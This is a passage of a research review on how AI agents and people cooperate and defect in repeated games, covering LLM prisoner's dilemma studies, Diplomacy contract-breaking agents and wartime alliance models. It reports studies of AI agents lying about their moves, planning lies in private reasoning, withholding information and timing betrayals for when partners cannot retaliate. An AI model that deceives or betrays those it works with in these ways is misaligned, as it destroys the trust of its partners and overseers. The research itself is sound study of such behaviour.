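*Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of a known end by changing what the prompt said about the length of the game. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played ten rounds against itself and each of the others, making 15 pairings.

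All five models cooperated in every round when the prompt gave the length as at least ten rounds. When it gave the length as exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game, and only then, while the other four models still cooperated throughout.

GPT-5's defection in round ten is much clearer evidence than a drop in an average. No model had defected before then, so GPT-5 wasn't retaliating. It cooperated in round ten when more rounds might follow, so the round number alone wasn't the reason either. With these payoffs, GPT-5 would score 32 points against each of the other models, and they would score 27. Two copies of GPT-5 would score 28 each.

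The comparison also shows why it matters whether a prompt states the total number of rounds. Play stopped after ten rounds in both versions, but the researchers told the models this in only one. If a prompt only numbers the rounds, a fall in cooperation in the last round can't be a response to a known end. It could be retaliation, or a gradual change as the history of moves grows longer.

Four of the five models did not defect in the known last round. Pal and colleagues find this remarkable because a player can see that defecting is its best move there without assuming anything about its partner.

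In separate tests, the researchers set the probability that the game would continue after each round to 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 or 0.5. To infer each model's strategy without watching it play, they asked it 50 times what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro became less cooperative in some situations as the expected length of the game fell. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B did not adjust their strategies.

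Claude Sonnet 4 always gave the same strategy, which was to defect after being exploited and cooperate after anything else, including mutual defection. A partner that always defects against this strategy gets 5 points, then 1, and keeps alternating. When the continuation probability is 0.5, that partner earns 7.33 points on average, compared with 6 for constant cooperation. The strategy is therefore easy to exploit, and the model kept to it even when the game was too short to make up for the loss.

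Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to the continuation probability but not to the known last round, so a model that responds to one kind of horizon may not respond to the other.

Affonso and Pal et al. both tested Llama 3.3 70B, the only model their studies share, and got almost opposite results. It never defected in Pal et al.'s ten-round games. In Affonso's games it cooperated only 20% of the time, and less often after its opponent had cooperated (14%) than after it had defected (22%).

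The two studies differed in several ways that could explain this. Pal and colleagues used settings that make a model's answers nearly repeatable, while Affonso used a setting that leaves more to chance and tested a wider range of games and opponents. According to Affonso's supplement, the letter that stood for cooperation may also have changed between rounds of the same game. If so, a model that kept repeating the same letter would seem to switch between cooperating and defecting at random. Neither study shows which difference was responsible, so a claim that Llama 3.3 70B cooperates to the end is meaningful only for a particular prompt and settings.

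### The same horizon in different words

An agent that calculates its best move should play the same game the same way however it is described. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) ran a test of this kind by giving six models the instructions from Pedro Dal Bó's 2005 experiment on people. In some sessions the prisoner's dilemma lasted a known 1, 2 or 4 rounds. In others it continued after each round with probability 0, 0.5 or 0.75, which gives the same expected lengths. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices over all rounds.

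| Expected rounds | People, known end | People, random end | Models, known end | Models, random end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 16 | 33 |
| 2 | 10 | 27 | 21 | 38 |
| 4 | 21 | 38 | 24 | 38 |

The first row is the most informative because its two versions of the game differ only in wording. A game that continues with probability zero has exactly one round. People behaved almost the same in both versions, but the models cooperated twice as often when the prompt mentioned a zero chance of continuing.

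Two models account for nearly all of this gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in 37.5% of the games described as having one round and in 100% of those described as continuing with probability zero. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, the rates were 25% and 62.5%. The rates for the other four models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, o1 and DeepSeek-R1) differed by less than 10 percentage points between the two descriptions. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever cooperated under either description.

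People also cooperated more when the continuation probability rose from 0.5 to 0.75, but the models on average did not. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models respond to whether there may be future rounds but not to how many to expect. The six models behaved so differently that this conclusion describes their average better than it describes any one model. The study also averages over all rounds, so only the one-round games show what happens in a last round, and each model made just 32 choices in each of those games. The prompt told each model it was a student taking part in an experiment, so some answers may be guesses about how a student would behave.

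In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) found a similar sensitivity to wording in a public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group as a whole gains 0.6 tokens while the contributor loses 0.6. Each player does best by contributing nothing, whatever the others do, so a known last round unravels cooperation as it does in the prisoner's dilemma.

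Teo tested one family of models, Qwen 2.5, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. (Parameters are the numbers adjusted in training, and models with more of them are usually more capable.) In the human data Teo used for comparison, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round over ten rounds. The models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size.

Teo then compared a ten-round game with an open-ended one that had an 80% chance of continuing after each round. Theory predicts higher contributions in the open-ended game, but only the instruction-tuned version of the largest model contributed more. It gave 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens, depending on how much randomness Teo allowed in its answers. The open-ended game would last only five rounds on average, compared with ten in the other, so the model was not simply contributing more because it expected more rounds.

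Yet the same model didn't reliably contribute less when the prompt announced the final round. Teo infers that it had learned to associate open-ended games with cooperation but did not work out what its position in the game implied. The second claim is less well supported than the first. The final-round prompt that Teo prints describes a ten-round game, lists the results of only the first two rounds, and then announces the final round. The model may have discounted the announcement because it contradicted the rest of the prompt, not because it couldn't reason about the end of the game. Contributions also didn't decline in the ordinary ten-round games, which is better evidence for Teo's view, though there the model had to work out the current round from the list of past results.

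### Whether defection moves earlier with practice

After playing many games of known length, people start to defect earlier in each game. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models do the same. The experiment placed five copies of one model in a group, and every pair played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt gave the exact number of rounds. Before the next set of games, each copy received an anonymous record of earlier play, so it could learn how the group behaved but couldn't recognise a partner.

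The five models were small and available for anyone to download: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-8B, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Olmo 3 7B Think. The last three write out their reasoning before answering.

Some models defected early and some switched back and forth, instead of following the orderly human pattern of cooperating for several rounds and then defecting for the rest. As Jung and colleagues point out, this makes the round of first defection a poor measure of unraveling for these models. A low value may mean only that the agent defected once in round two for no clear reason. Beginners in the human experiments also switched back and forth before settling on threshold strategies, but the models' weights were fixed, so they could learn only from the record in the prompt.

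The researchers also told two of the five copies to behave as resilient cooperators and not to exploit the final rounds, then compared the other three with an uninstructed group. This mix resembles the one in the twenty-day experiment by Mao and colleagues, where about 40% of people refused to defect first. The cooperators delayed the others' first defection by about 1.3 rounds in Qwen3-8B and 0.5 in the DeepSeek model, but made almost no difference in Olmo or Llama. In Gemma, the others defected almost three rounds earlier. Resilient cooperators therefore don't stabilise every population of models, perhaps because they can help only if a model identifies cooperation as worth preserving.

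Qwen3-8B's written reasoning shows one way in which cooperation fails without any backward induction. In a separate game of thirty rounds, it let p be the chance that its opponent would cooperate and compared the two choices:

- cooperating brings 3p
- defecting brings 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1

Qwen3-8B defected in round three because the expected payoff from defecting, 4p + 1, is always larger than the expected payoff from cooperating. This calculation is correct for the last round, but in round three it leaves out everything the opponent might do in the 27 rounds that follow.

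Jung and colleagues then added a reminder that the best choice for a single round may not produce the highest total. With the reminder, Qwen3-8B cooperated more in the group games and defected later. In the thirty-round games, its cooperation rate had been 53 percentage points higher with generous opponents than with exploitative ones, and the reminder increased this difference to 80 points. Llama 3.1 8B changed little. If Qwen3-8B had been reasoning backward from the known end, a general reminder about later rounds should not have mattered much, because such reasoning already takes them into account. The model had more likely been ignoring them.

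Agents can also learn from experience to defect at the end of a game. In the 2025 curriculum experiment, some agents learned from practice games to defect in the last of three rounds. This makes it harder to attribute a deployed agent's behaviour to the underlying model alone, since what the agent has stored from earlier games may also affect how it acts.

### Calculation, textbook knowledge or a disposition to cooperate

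The models that defect only in the last round may be calculating. GPT-5 is the best evidence for this, because it defected when the end was known, cooperated when it was unknown, and became less cooperative in some situations when the continuation probability fell. But any calculation they do doesn't extend far ahead. Neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 3 Pro showed any sign of defecting in round nine because it expected its partner to defect in round ten.

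In these experiments, stopping after one step of backward reasoning was also sensible. GPT-5's partners, apart from its own copy, would have cooperated to the end. If GPT-5 had defected against one of them in round nine and the partner had then retaliated, it would have scored 30 points instead of the 32 available from defecting only in round ten. To find out whether such a model can reason further back, researchers would have to pair it with partners that it knows will defect in round ten and see whether it defects in round nine.

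Another possibility is that the models recall what textbooks say about such games. The use of neutral letters doesn't rule this out, because a model could recognise the game from its standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Recall would explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded to the mention of a continuation probability that was zero, and why the largest Qwen 2.5 model distinguished between finite and open-ended games but not reliably between a final round and any other. It explains last-round defection less well, because the textbook argument for a game of known length leads to defection from round one, which is how GPT-5 Nano played. In its written reasoning, GPT-5 Nano used the words "optimal" and "equilibrium" almost three times as often as Claude Opus 4.6 did. But the literature also offers the practical advice to reciprocate until near the end, and a model that had learned this advice would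 play like Gemini 3 Pro.

According to Affonso, the Gemini 3 models often wrote about trust and reputation through round nine, then switched to words such as "defect" and "strategic". This suggests that their written reasoning responded to the last round, but their vocabulary would change in the same way whether they calculated the best move or recalled a rule to defect in last rounds. An experiment could distinguish the two by giving cooperation a higher payoff than defection in round ten only. An agent that calculates would then cooperate in that round, while one following the rule would still defect.

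For the larger Claude models, Affonso favours a third explanation, that training has disposed them to cooperate for its own sake. These models mentioned fairness and mutual benefit in their reasoning two to three times as often as other developers' models did, even in the last round. Affonso acknowledges that they might instead not be inclined to apply backward induction. An experimenter could check by asking a model which choice in round ten would earn more points. If it correctly answers "defect" but still cooperates, it has not overlooked the gain from defecting.

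If this cooperation is a disposition, it may be a weak one. Pal and colleagues added one-sentence instructions to the prompt for a game of unspecified length. Telling the agent to maximise its own points made Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro defect almost always. Telling it to exploit the other agent as much as possible made all five models defect constantly, except that GPT-5 and Llama did not always defect in the first round. Claude Sonnet 4 is older than the models in Affonso's study, and none of these experiments gave Opus 4.6 such instructions in a game with a known end. Still, a company that deploys a trading agent is quite likely to tell it to maximise profit, so results from neutral prompts may overstate how often deployed agents cooperate.

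The three explanations may apply to different models. The evidence for one-step calculation is strongest in GPT-5, and the evidence for a response to wording is strongest in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Qwen 2.5 model. A disposition to cooperate is plausible for Opus 4.6, but the experiments have not distinguished it from a failure to notice the gain from defecting.

How often an agent cooperates in the last round matters more to its partner than why it does. In the ten-day trade, if A is sure that B will cooperate on day nine, A should cooperate that day too, provided B is at least 50% likely to cooperate on day ten, as the earlier calculation for uncertain partners showed.

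Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 fall far below this threshold, so against either, A would earn most by defecting on day nine. Opus 4.6's average of 57% is just above it, but A needs the rate for partners that have never defected, which is probably higher. In that case, A can safely cooperate through day nine, then defect on day ten and collect 5 points while B gets nothing. Affonso calls this kind of cooperation robust to end-game exploitation, but that is true only in the sense that such an agent won't exploit its partner, because its partner can still exploit it.

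A also has to know which version of a model B is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 had nearly the same overall cooperation rate in Affonso's games, 69% and 71%, but in the last round Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 32% of its games and Sonnet 4.6 in 59%. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro overall, at 36% compared with 56%, but neither cooperated in round ten. A therefore can't infer much about the last round from an average cooperation rate. To estimate how likely B is to cooperate on day ten, A needs a record of how the same version behaved, under similar instructions, in games where it knew which round was last.

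## Agents that keep agreements until late in the game

In the experiments so far, the agents usually had a date, or at least a number of rounds, to plan around. Allies often have neither and know only that one of them will eventually gain by betraying the other, and that the best time to do so is when the victim can no longer retaliate. Players of the board game Diplomacy are in this position, and researchers have used the game to test whether the threat of punishment makes AI agents keep their agreements.

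Seven players compete on a map of Europe divided into provinces, some of which are supply centres. Each tries to own a majority of the supply centres, so at most one can win outright. A unit can help another player's unit overcome resistance, so players make progress by teaming up. They negotiate before each turn, but the rules don't oblige anyone to keep a promise, and all players enter their moves at the same time.

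Two allies in Diplomacy know from the start that they can't both win, but they can't use backward induction to work out when their alliance will break. The game has between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal actions per turn, compared with fewer than 100 in chess, so even a computer has to estimate from the current position who is likely to win.

### Contracts that cover one turn

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues ran the central experiment on this question at DeepMind and reported it in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022). Their agents are older than the language-model agents in the previous section and don't use language. Each agent uses one neural network to propose moves and another to estimate each player's chance of winning. Both networks learned first from human games and then by reinforcement learning. The researchers kept the networks fixed and added a procedure for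 pairs of agents to negotiate contracts, each covering only the next turn.

In one version, agents can agree only to a peace contract. Under it, neither side may move into a province that the other occupies, enter or hold one of the other's supply centres, or help another unit to do so. The contract takes effect if both sides propose it. An agent proposes it if, by simulating the next turn, it estimates that it is more likely to win with the contract than without it.

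In the other version, a contract fixes every move that both sides will make. Each agent can propose one contract to each other player, and then picks one of the contracts that involve it. Two agents have a deal only if they pick the same one. To find a contract that its partner might accept, an agent estimates how much each side would gain compared with having no deal, and looks for the contract with the largest product of the two gains. Game theorists call this the Nash bargaining solution. If one contract adds 4 percentage points to A's chance of winning and 1 to B's, and another adds 3 and 2, the products are 4 and 6, so the second contract scores higher.

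Kramár and colleagues first made the contracts impossible to break. When contracts fixed every move, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't. With peace contracts, they won up to 1.56 times as often. A negotiator's advantage grew with the number of other negotiators in the game.

### Signing contracts and breaking them

The researchers then let some agents break their contracts. A Simple Deviator signs contracts like the other agents but then chooses its moves as if it had signed nothing. A Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the contract, compares its best move that breaks the contract with its best move that keeps it, and breaks the contract whenever that looks even slightly better.

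Both types won more often than the honest negotiators, and the Conditional Deviator won two to three times as often. The honest agents were not programmed to respond to broken contracts, so they kept signing new ones with partners that had just cheated them.

Kramár and colleagues built two kinds of agent that respond to broken contracts. A Binary Negotiator refuses all contracts for the rest of the game with a partner that has broken one, which is close to grim trigger. A Sanctioning Agent goes further and picks the move that maximises its own chance of winning minus the deviator's chance.

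| A's move | A's chance of winning | B's chance of winning | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack a third player | 20% | 30% | −10 |
| Attack B | 17% | 22% | −5 |

If A is a Sanctioning Agent, it attacks B once B has cheated it. A accepts a 3 percentage point drop in its own chance of winning to lower B's by 8 points. The other players keep dealing with B until B cheats them too, so cheating A doesn't hurt B's reputation with them.

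When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, a deviator won much less often than a Sanctioning Agent. Binary Negotiators also greatly reduced the deviators' advantage, but deviators could still win more often than they did when the game had few Binary Negotiators.

### Waiting until retaliation is weak

The Conditional Deviator does badly against Sanctioning Agents because it provokes them early in the game for tiny gains. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed a Learned Deviator that picks its moment. It has only one chance to cheat each defensive partner, since that partner will never reach an agreement with it again. Each turn it calculates two numbers:

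- **Immediate gain:** its chance of winning with its best contract-breaking move, minus its chance with its best contract-keeping move.
- **Power to retaliate:** the smaller of two figures, namely the chance of winning that its strongest contract partner would have after the breach, and the combined chance of all the remaining players.

The Learned Deviator keeps every contract until the first turn in which its gain from deviating is above one threshold and the other player's power to retaliate is below another. From then on it plays like a Conditional Deviator. It defects when the position on the board meets these conditions, whereas a threshold strategy in the ten-day trade defects on a particular day.

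The second number, the power to retaliate, is low if the partner is weak, because it can't do much harm. It is also low if the partner is far ahead of the other remaining players, because such a partner probably has reason to attack the deviator already, so provoking it adds little risk. Suppose the deviator would have a 60% chance of winning after a breach. If its strongest partner has a 10% chance and the others have 30% between them, the power to retaliate is 10%. If the partner has 35% and the others have 5%, it is 5%.

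The researchers searched for the best thresholds by trying a range of pairs, each in more than 40,000 games between one Learned Deviator and six Sanctioning Agents. The table gives the results for the best pair under each kind of contract.

| | Peace contracts | Contracts that fix every move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contracts honoured | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
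| Games with a breach that the deviator won | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Advantage over a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |

In most games, the Learned Deviator never broke a contract. In the rest, it first broke one in roughly the last fifth of the game.

The deviator won over half of the games in which it broke a contract, but it would have won many of them anyway, because it waits until its rivals are weak. The last row is a better measure of how much cheating helps. If every game has a single winner, an advantage of 1.7% means that the deviator wins about 14.5% of games and each Sanctioning Agent about 14.3%. Some of this advantage may be luck, since the margin of error on such a comparison would be almost 3% with 40,000 games, and the researchers picked the best of several settings.

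Kramár and colleagues designed the agent to wait and then strike, and the search only set the two thresholds, so calling this behavior "learned" overstates the result. Low thresholds would have made the agent cheat early, but the search settled on thresholds that made it cheat late and rarely. People who play Diplomacy also sometimes keep their promises for a long time before one decisive breach. Kramár and colleagues suggest that the game's design rewards this by making a breach advantageous when the victim would find it hard to respond.

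### Why sanctions delay defection without preventing it

A sanction deters an agent from breaking an agreement only if the agent would lose more from the sanction than it would gain from the breach. In Diplomacy, the cheated partner has to carry out the sanction with its own units, in whatever turns remain. Suppose breaking a contract with A would add 5 percentage points to B's chance of winning, and A's retaliation would take away 8, so B keeps the contract. If A then loses half its units and its retaliation would take away only 3, B breaks the contract.

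Making A more vindictive doesn't solve the problem. Even if A ignored its own chance of winning and only attacked B, it could use only the units it has left. It also can't punish B after the turn in which B wins, just as neither agent in the ten-day trade can punish the other on day eleven. A sanction has to reach beyond the game to deter the final breach, for example by taking a deposit or warning B's future partners.

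The Learned Deviator had easy opponents in one respect, because Sanctioning Agents react to a broken contract but never anticipate one. They run on the same networks as the deviator, so in principle they could estimate its gain from a breach and their own power to retaliate, see that a breach was close, and either refuse to sign or break the contract first. If the deviator expected this, it would have a reason to cheat earlier, and the breach could move back toward the start of the game, as it does when both agents in the ten-day trade predict each other. The breach at turn 82 of 101 is therefore a good response to partners that punish breaches but don't predict them, and it may come later than it would among agents that do both.

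The sanctions are not entirely stable either. Kramár and colleagues examined what would happen if the agents kept learning, and found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only near an equilibrium, so an agent can still gain a little by changing its behaviour. This resembles Radner's epsilon-equilibrium, in which players ignore small gains.

A Sanctioning Agent can gain by breaking contracts itself, late and rarely, like the Learned Deviator, or by no longer punishing agents that break them. In the example above, A gives up 3 percentage points to hurt B after B has already cheated, whereas a purely self-interested A would attack the third player. Unlike an agent that plays two-sided grim trigger, a Sanctioning Agent carries out its threat at a loss, and only because its designers designed it to punish.

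While breaches are rare, agents lose almost nothing by being inclined to punish them, so the population is close to stable. But if more agents began to cheat, agents that punished them all would do worse than agents that had given up punishing. Kramár and colleagues suggest that playing many games against the same opponents would give agents a stronger incentive to cooperate.

### Learning agents that can't form an alliance

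The Diplomacy agents had a negotiating procedure from the start. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues showed in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) that learning agents without one may never form an alliance. In their three-player Gifting game, each player starts with five chips of its own colour and, on its turn, either gives one of them to another player or discards it. The game ends after fifteen turns, when no player has any chips of its own colour left. The player with the most chips wins 1 point, and tied players share it.

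If everyone discards, all three finish with no chips and get a third of a point each. Two players that give each other their chips get half a point each, and the third gets nothing. But if one of the two collects its ally's chips and discards its own, it wins alone. The table shows the payoffs for A and B if the third player always discards.

| | B gives its chips to A | B discards |
| --- | --- | --- |
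| A gives its chips to B | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1 |
| A discards | 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs T = 1, R = 1/2, P = 1/3 and S = 0. Hughes and colleagues call it an alliance dilemma, a game in which two players would benefit from an alliance against the others but each risks being cheated by its ally or is tempted to cheat. In 54% of the 1,000 three-player games they generated at random, two players faced an alliance dilemma for at least one fixed strategy of the third player.

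Gifting also has a known last turn. Whoever moves last gains nothing by giving a chip away, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, so discarding every chip is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Three ordinary reinforcement learning agents quickly learned to do this. When the researchers replaced one agent with a program that copied the first agent's moves, the first agent learned to give, and the two shared the win. The agents learned to respond to a reciprocator but not to reciprocate, much like the agents that learned to cooperate with tit for tat but not with each other.

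Hughes and colleagues then let the agents sign contracts. On each turn, an agent could name a partner, an action for that partner and one for itself. If two agents made matching offers, the software forced both to act as promised. Two agents with this ability learned to form an alliance and shut out a third that lacked it. When all three could sign, they competed for partners, gave away more chips and discarded fewer. In fifty test games, players that signed more contracts to give chips tended to finish with more chips.

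In a final version, agents could break their contracts, but an agent that failed to do what it had promised within six turns lost 1 point, as much as it could win in the whole game. This penalty made learning harder. Early in training, agents move almost at random and break contracts by accident, so they learn that signing leads to penalties and stop signing before they are competent enough to keep a promise. To prevent this, the researchers made the agents offer randomly chosen contracts at least half the time during training.

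The agents first signed contracts to discard, which promised nothing they weren't already doing. Later they discovered contracts to give and formed two-player alliances, but they gave away fewer chips than agents with binding contracts. Hughes and colleagues think this is probably because agents sometimes broke the punishable contracts, so some fear of being cheated and some temptation to cheat remained.

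This fine avoids two weaknesses of the Sanctioning Agents in Diplomacy. The cheated agent gives up nothing to impose it, and it doesn't shrink when that agent is losing. It needs a rule for contracts signed near the end of the game, because their six turns may run past the last turn. If such a contract simply lapses, an agent can break it without being fined, and end-game defection returns.

### Language models that announce one move and make another

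An agent that makes promises in ordinary language can also state its intentions privately, which gives some evidence of whether it plans to break those promises. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group, read all the announcements, and then chose its actual move. Afterwards it rated how much it trusted each of the others, and its next planning prompt included those ratings.

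One of the games, the Diner's Dilemma, is a five-player prisoner's dilemma. The diners split the bill equally, and each does better by ordering the expensive dish whatever the others order. Each gets 2 points if all order the expensive dish and 3 if all order the cheap one. In groups made up only of GPT-5.2, the agents broke their announcements 96.7% of the time by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. Their private plans almost always already contained the lie.

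The same model broke only 15.3% of its announcements in a game where everyone's reward depends on the player who makes the least effort. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in that game, but 61.9% in one where everyone loses unless someone volunteers. A model's honesty in one game therefore poorly predicts its honesty in another.

An agent can break an announcement without betraying its group. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.4% of its announcements by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. Its groups earned 2.99 points per agent, almost as much as they could get if every agent cooperated.

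The next table shows how often agents broke their announcements as the games went on, as a percentage, in groups of one model.

| Model and game | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, Diner's Dilemma | 90 | 97 | 100 | 94 | 92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Diner's Dilemma | 100 | 6 | 22 | 28 | 21 |
| GPT-5.2, public goods | 97 | 62 | 11 | 1 | 5 |
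| Claude Opus 4.6, public goods | 100 | 17 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, public goods | 89 | 87 | 87 | 91 | 90 |
| GPT-5.2, Volunteer's Dilemma | 10 | 19 | 36 | 33 | 33 |

None of these groups behaved like the Learned Deviator, which keeps its promises for most of the game and then breaks one. Several instead lied almost every time in round one and much less often later, probably because a lie works only on someone who believes it. After a first round in which every agent lied, the Claude agents gave each other the lowest possible trust rating.

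Agents that became honest did not always become cooperative. In the Diner's Dilemma, the Claude agents kept ordering the expensive dish in nearly every round but mostly stopped pretending they wouldn't. In the public goods game, GPT-5.2 ended up contributing almost nothing and saying so, while the Claude agents' payoffs rose from 5 points to about 6, which corresponds to each agent contributing roughly two of its five tokens.

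This record is surprising for Claude Opus 4.6, which cooperated on its first move in every cooperation game it played in Affonso's study. The prompts may explain some of the difference. *When Agents Lie* instructs each agent to make a strategic decision that maximises its outcome, and Pal and colleagues found that a similar instruction made several models defect almost always.

Promise-breaking clearly rose over time in only one case, GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where only 4.5% of the breaches were planned. In most breaches, the agent seems to have announced its move sincerely and then switched after reading the others' announcements.

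Even a planned breach in this experiment involves little foresight. An agent writes a new plan at the start of every round, so "planned" means it intended the lie a few steps earlier in the same round. An agent that cooperates for eight rounds in order to cheat in the ninth would look honest until then. The prompts also don't include the number of rounds, so the lack of a jump in round ten doesn't show how agents would act in a round they knew was the last.

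Promises did the most damage in mixed groups, where some agents believed them. When one Llama agent played the Diner's Dilemma with four Claude agents and announced first, it earned 0.02 points a round and they earned 2.62. Shi and colleagues explain that Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced it, while the Claude agents ordered the expensive one regardless. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted through the tenth, so Llama was betrayed from the start and did not learn from it. However, two Llama agents in a group with three GPT-5.2 agents earned more than their partners.

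The private prompt may partly explain the high rate of planned lies, because it asks separately what the agent will do and what it will say, which suggests that the two might differ. Four of the same researchers tested this in a simulation where agents gather resources and write messages freely, with no prompt that mentions deception or strategy. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 agents still deceived each other, even when their goals were fully aligned. Among agents with aligned goals, rounds with impulsive deception outnumbered rounds with planned deception by about four to one. The ratio was reversed among agents with competing goals.

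In 61% to 93% of the rounds that involved planned deception, the agents withheld information and sent no deceptive messages. Counting broken contracts, as the Diplomacy experiment did, would miss this, because an agent preparing to attack an ally can stop offering peace without breaking any contract it has signed.

Outright fabrication was two to seven times as common in the late rounds of the simulation as in the early ones, as the agents' settlement ran out of resources. This is the closest of these results to a late betrayal, but the agents may have been reacting to the shortage without having planned anything. To detect a planned betrayal, an experimenter could tell agents when the game ends, or let their allies gradually weaken, and ask them privately from the first round when they expect to break their promises. An agent that names a late round, keeps its promises until then and breaks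 them on schedule has planned its own betrayal, as the Learned Deviator's designers did for that agent.

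## Alliances whose members expect to turn on each other

Allies in a war want to beat the enemy, but each also wants the larger share of what they win, so they can often foresee when their cooperation will break down. *Brothers in arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) collects historical examples. Britain and France cooperated on economic matters for most of the First World War, then competed for compensation from Germany once victory was certain. In January 1941, almost a year before the United States entered the Second World War, American planners warned their army and navy representatives that the British always had their own postwar interests in mind.

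When allies expect to quarrel over the spoils, their alliance can weaken long before victory, because they have less to gain from winning. In a group of three or more, however, expecting a later quarrel can keep the members together.

### What a later quarrel costs during the war

Economists often model a war as a contest in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If the allies put in 50 units of effort and their enemy puts in 100, the allies have a one-third chance of winning. Neither side gets its effort back, win or lose. Let A and B be the allies, C the outsider they are fighting, and V the prize.

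As with the ten-day trade, it is easiest to start at the end. Suppose A and B have beaten C and now fight each other for the whole prize. If A spends a and B spends b, A expects

V × a/(a + b) − a

An extra unit of effort lowers A's payoff by 1 and raises its expected prize by Vb/(a + b)², so A adds effort until the two are equal. B faces the same choice, so a = b and the condition becomes V/(4a) = 1. Each therefore puts in V/4 of effort. Each has an even chance of winning V, so its expected payoff after subtracting effort is V/2 − V/4 = V/4. If they had shared the prize peacefully, each would have had V/2.

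Now go back to the war against C. Let v be what victory is worth to each ally, X the allies' combined effort and c the outsider's effort. All three players stop where an extra unit of effort brings in exactly what it costs:

- for each ally, v × c/(X + c)² = 1
- for C, V × X/(X + c)² = 1

It follows that vc = VX, so the two sides' efforts stand in the same ratio as the values they put on winning. The alliance's chance of victory is

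X/(X + c) = v/(v + V)

If the allies will share the prize peacefully, v is V/2 and their chance of winning is 1/3. If they will fight over it, v is V/4 and their chance falls to 1/5. The table gives the full results for a prize of 450.

| | Allies will share | Allies will fight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of victory to each ally | 225 | 112.5 |
| Allies' combined effort | 50 | 18 |
| Outsider's effort | 100 | 72 |
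| Alliance's chance of winning | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Allies' combined expected payoff | 100 | 27 |
| Outsider's expected payoff | 200 | 288 |

The later fight reduces the allies' expected payoff by almost three quarters. Even if they were going to share the prize peacefully, they would win only a third of the time, because each bears the full burden of its own effort but gets half of the prize. If they could choose their combined effort as a single player would, they would value victory at V and win half the time.

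In this model, no member of the alliance breaks a promise before victory. Expected defection still undermines earlier cooperation because it shrinks the reward for cooperating, whereas in the repeated prisoner's dilemma it does so by making punishment impossible.

### What people do after winning together

Ke and colleagues tested the model with students in Munich. The computer assigned the roles of A, B and C. In some groups, allies who won had to split the prize equally, while in others they had to fight over it. Another set of students played only the final fight, against a stranger.

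The published results fit the theory. Ke and colleagues report that allies put less effort into beating the outsider when they expected to fight each other afterward than when they would share the prize. Former allies also fought each other harder than strangers did.

Both findings need some caution, because a 2010 draft of the study reports neither. It describes 240 participants playing twelve rounds each. In the later rounds, the allies' average spending gave them about a 52% chance of beating the outsider when they would share afterward and 45% when they would fight each other. Most of that drop came from the outsider spending more, and the change in the allies' own effort was not statistically significant. Former allies fought each other about as hard as strangers did. In the draft, the two allies' combined effort also roughly matched the outsider's, whereas a Max Planck Society account,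 *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window* (2012), puts it at only half of the outsider's.

The students' questionnaire answers in the draft suggest that the prospect of a fight mattered to them. About 48% of the allies who would have to fight said they had tried to spend less than their partner, compared with about 32% of those who would share. Some also felt a degree of loyalty. Among former allies, 37.5% said they tried to keep spending low for both sides in the final fight, compared with 17% of strangers, but this did not noticeably reduce what they spent.

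The model also predicts poorly how much people spend. In the draft, allies that expected to fight each other spent a combined total of over seven times the predicted 18 tokens. Sheremeta (2015) reviewed similar experiments in *Behavior in Group Contests* and found that almost all reported spending well above the prediction. People may overspend because they enjoy winning for its own sake, make mistakes, or want to help their own group. Most of the experiments nonetheless confirmed the theory's predictions about what makes people spend more or less.

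### Letting the winners choose

In the first experiment, the rules decided whether the allies fought. Ke, Konrad and Morath (2015), in *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*, let the winners decide for themselves. The experiment had 282 participants, who each played 24 rounds with changing partners. After a victory, each ally chose either to split the prize or to fight. If both chose to split, they did so. If they disagreed, they fought with a probability of 90%. (The remaining 10% gave an ally a reason to choose peace even if it expected its partner to fight.)

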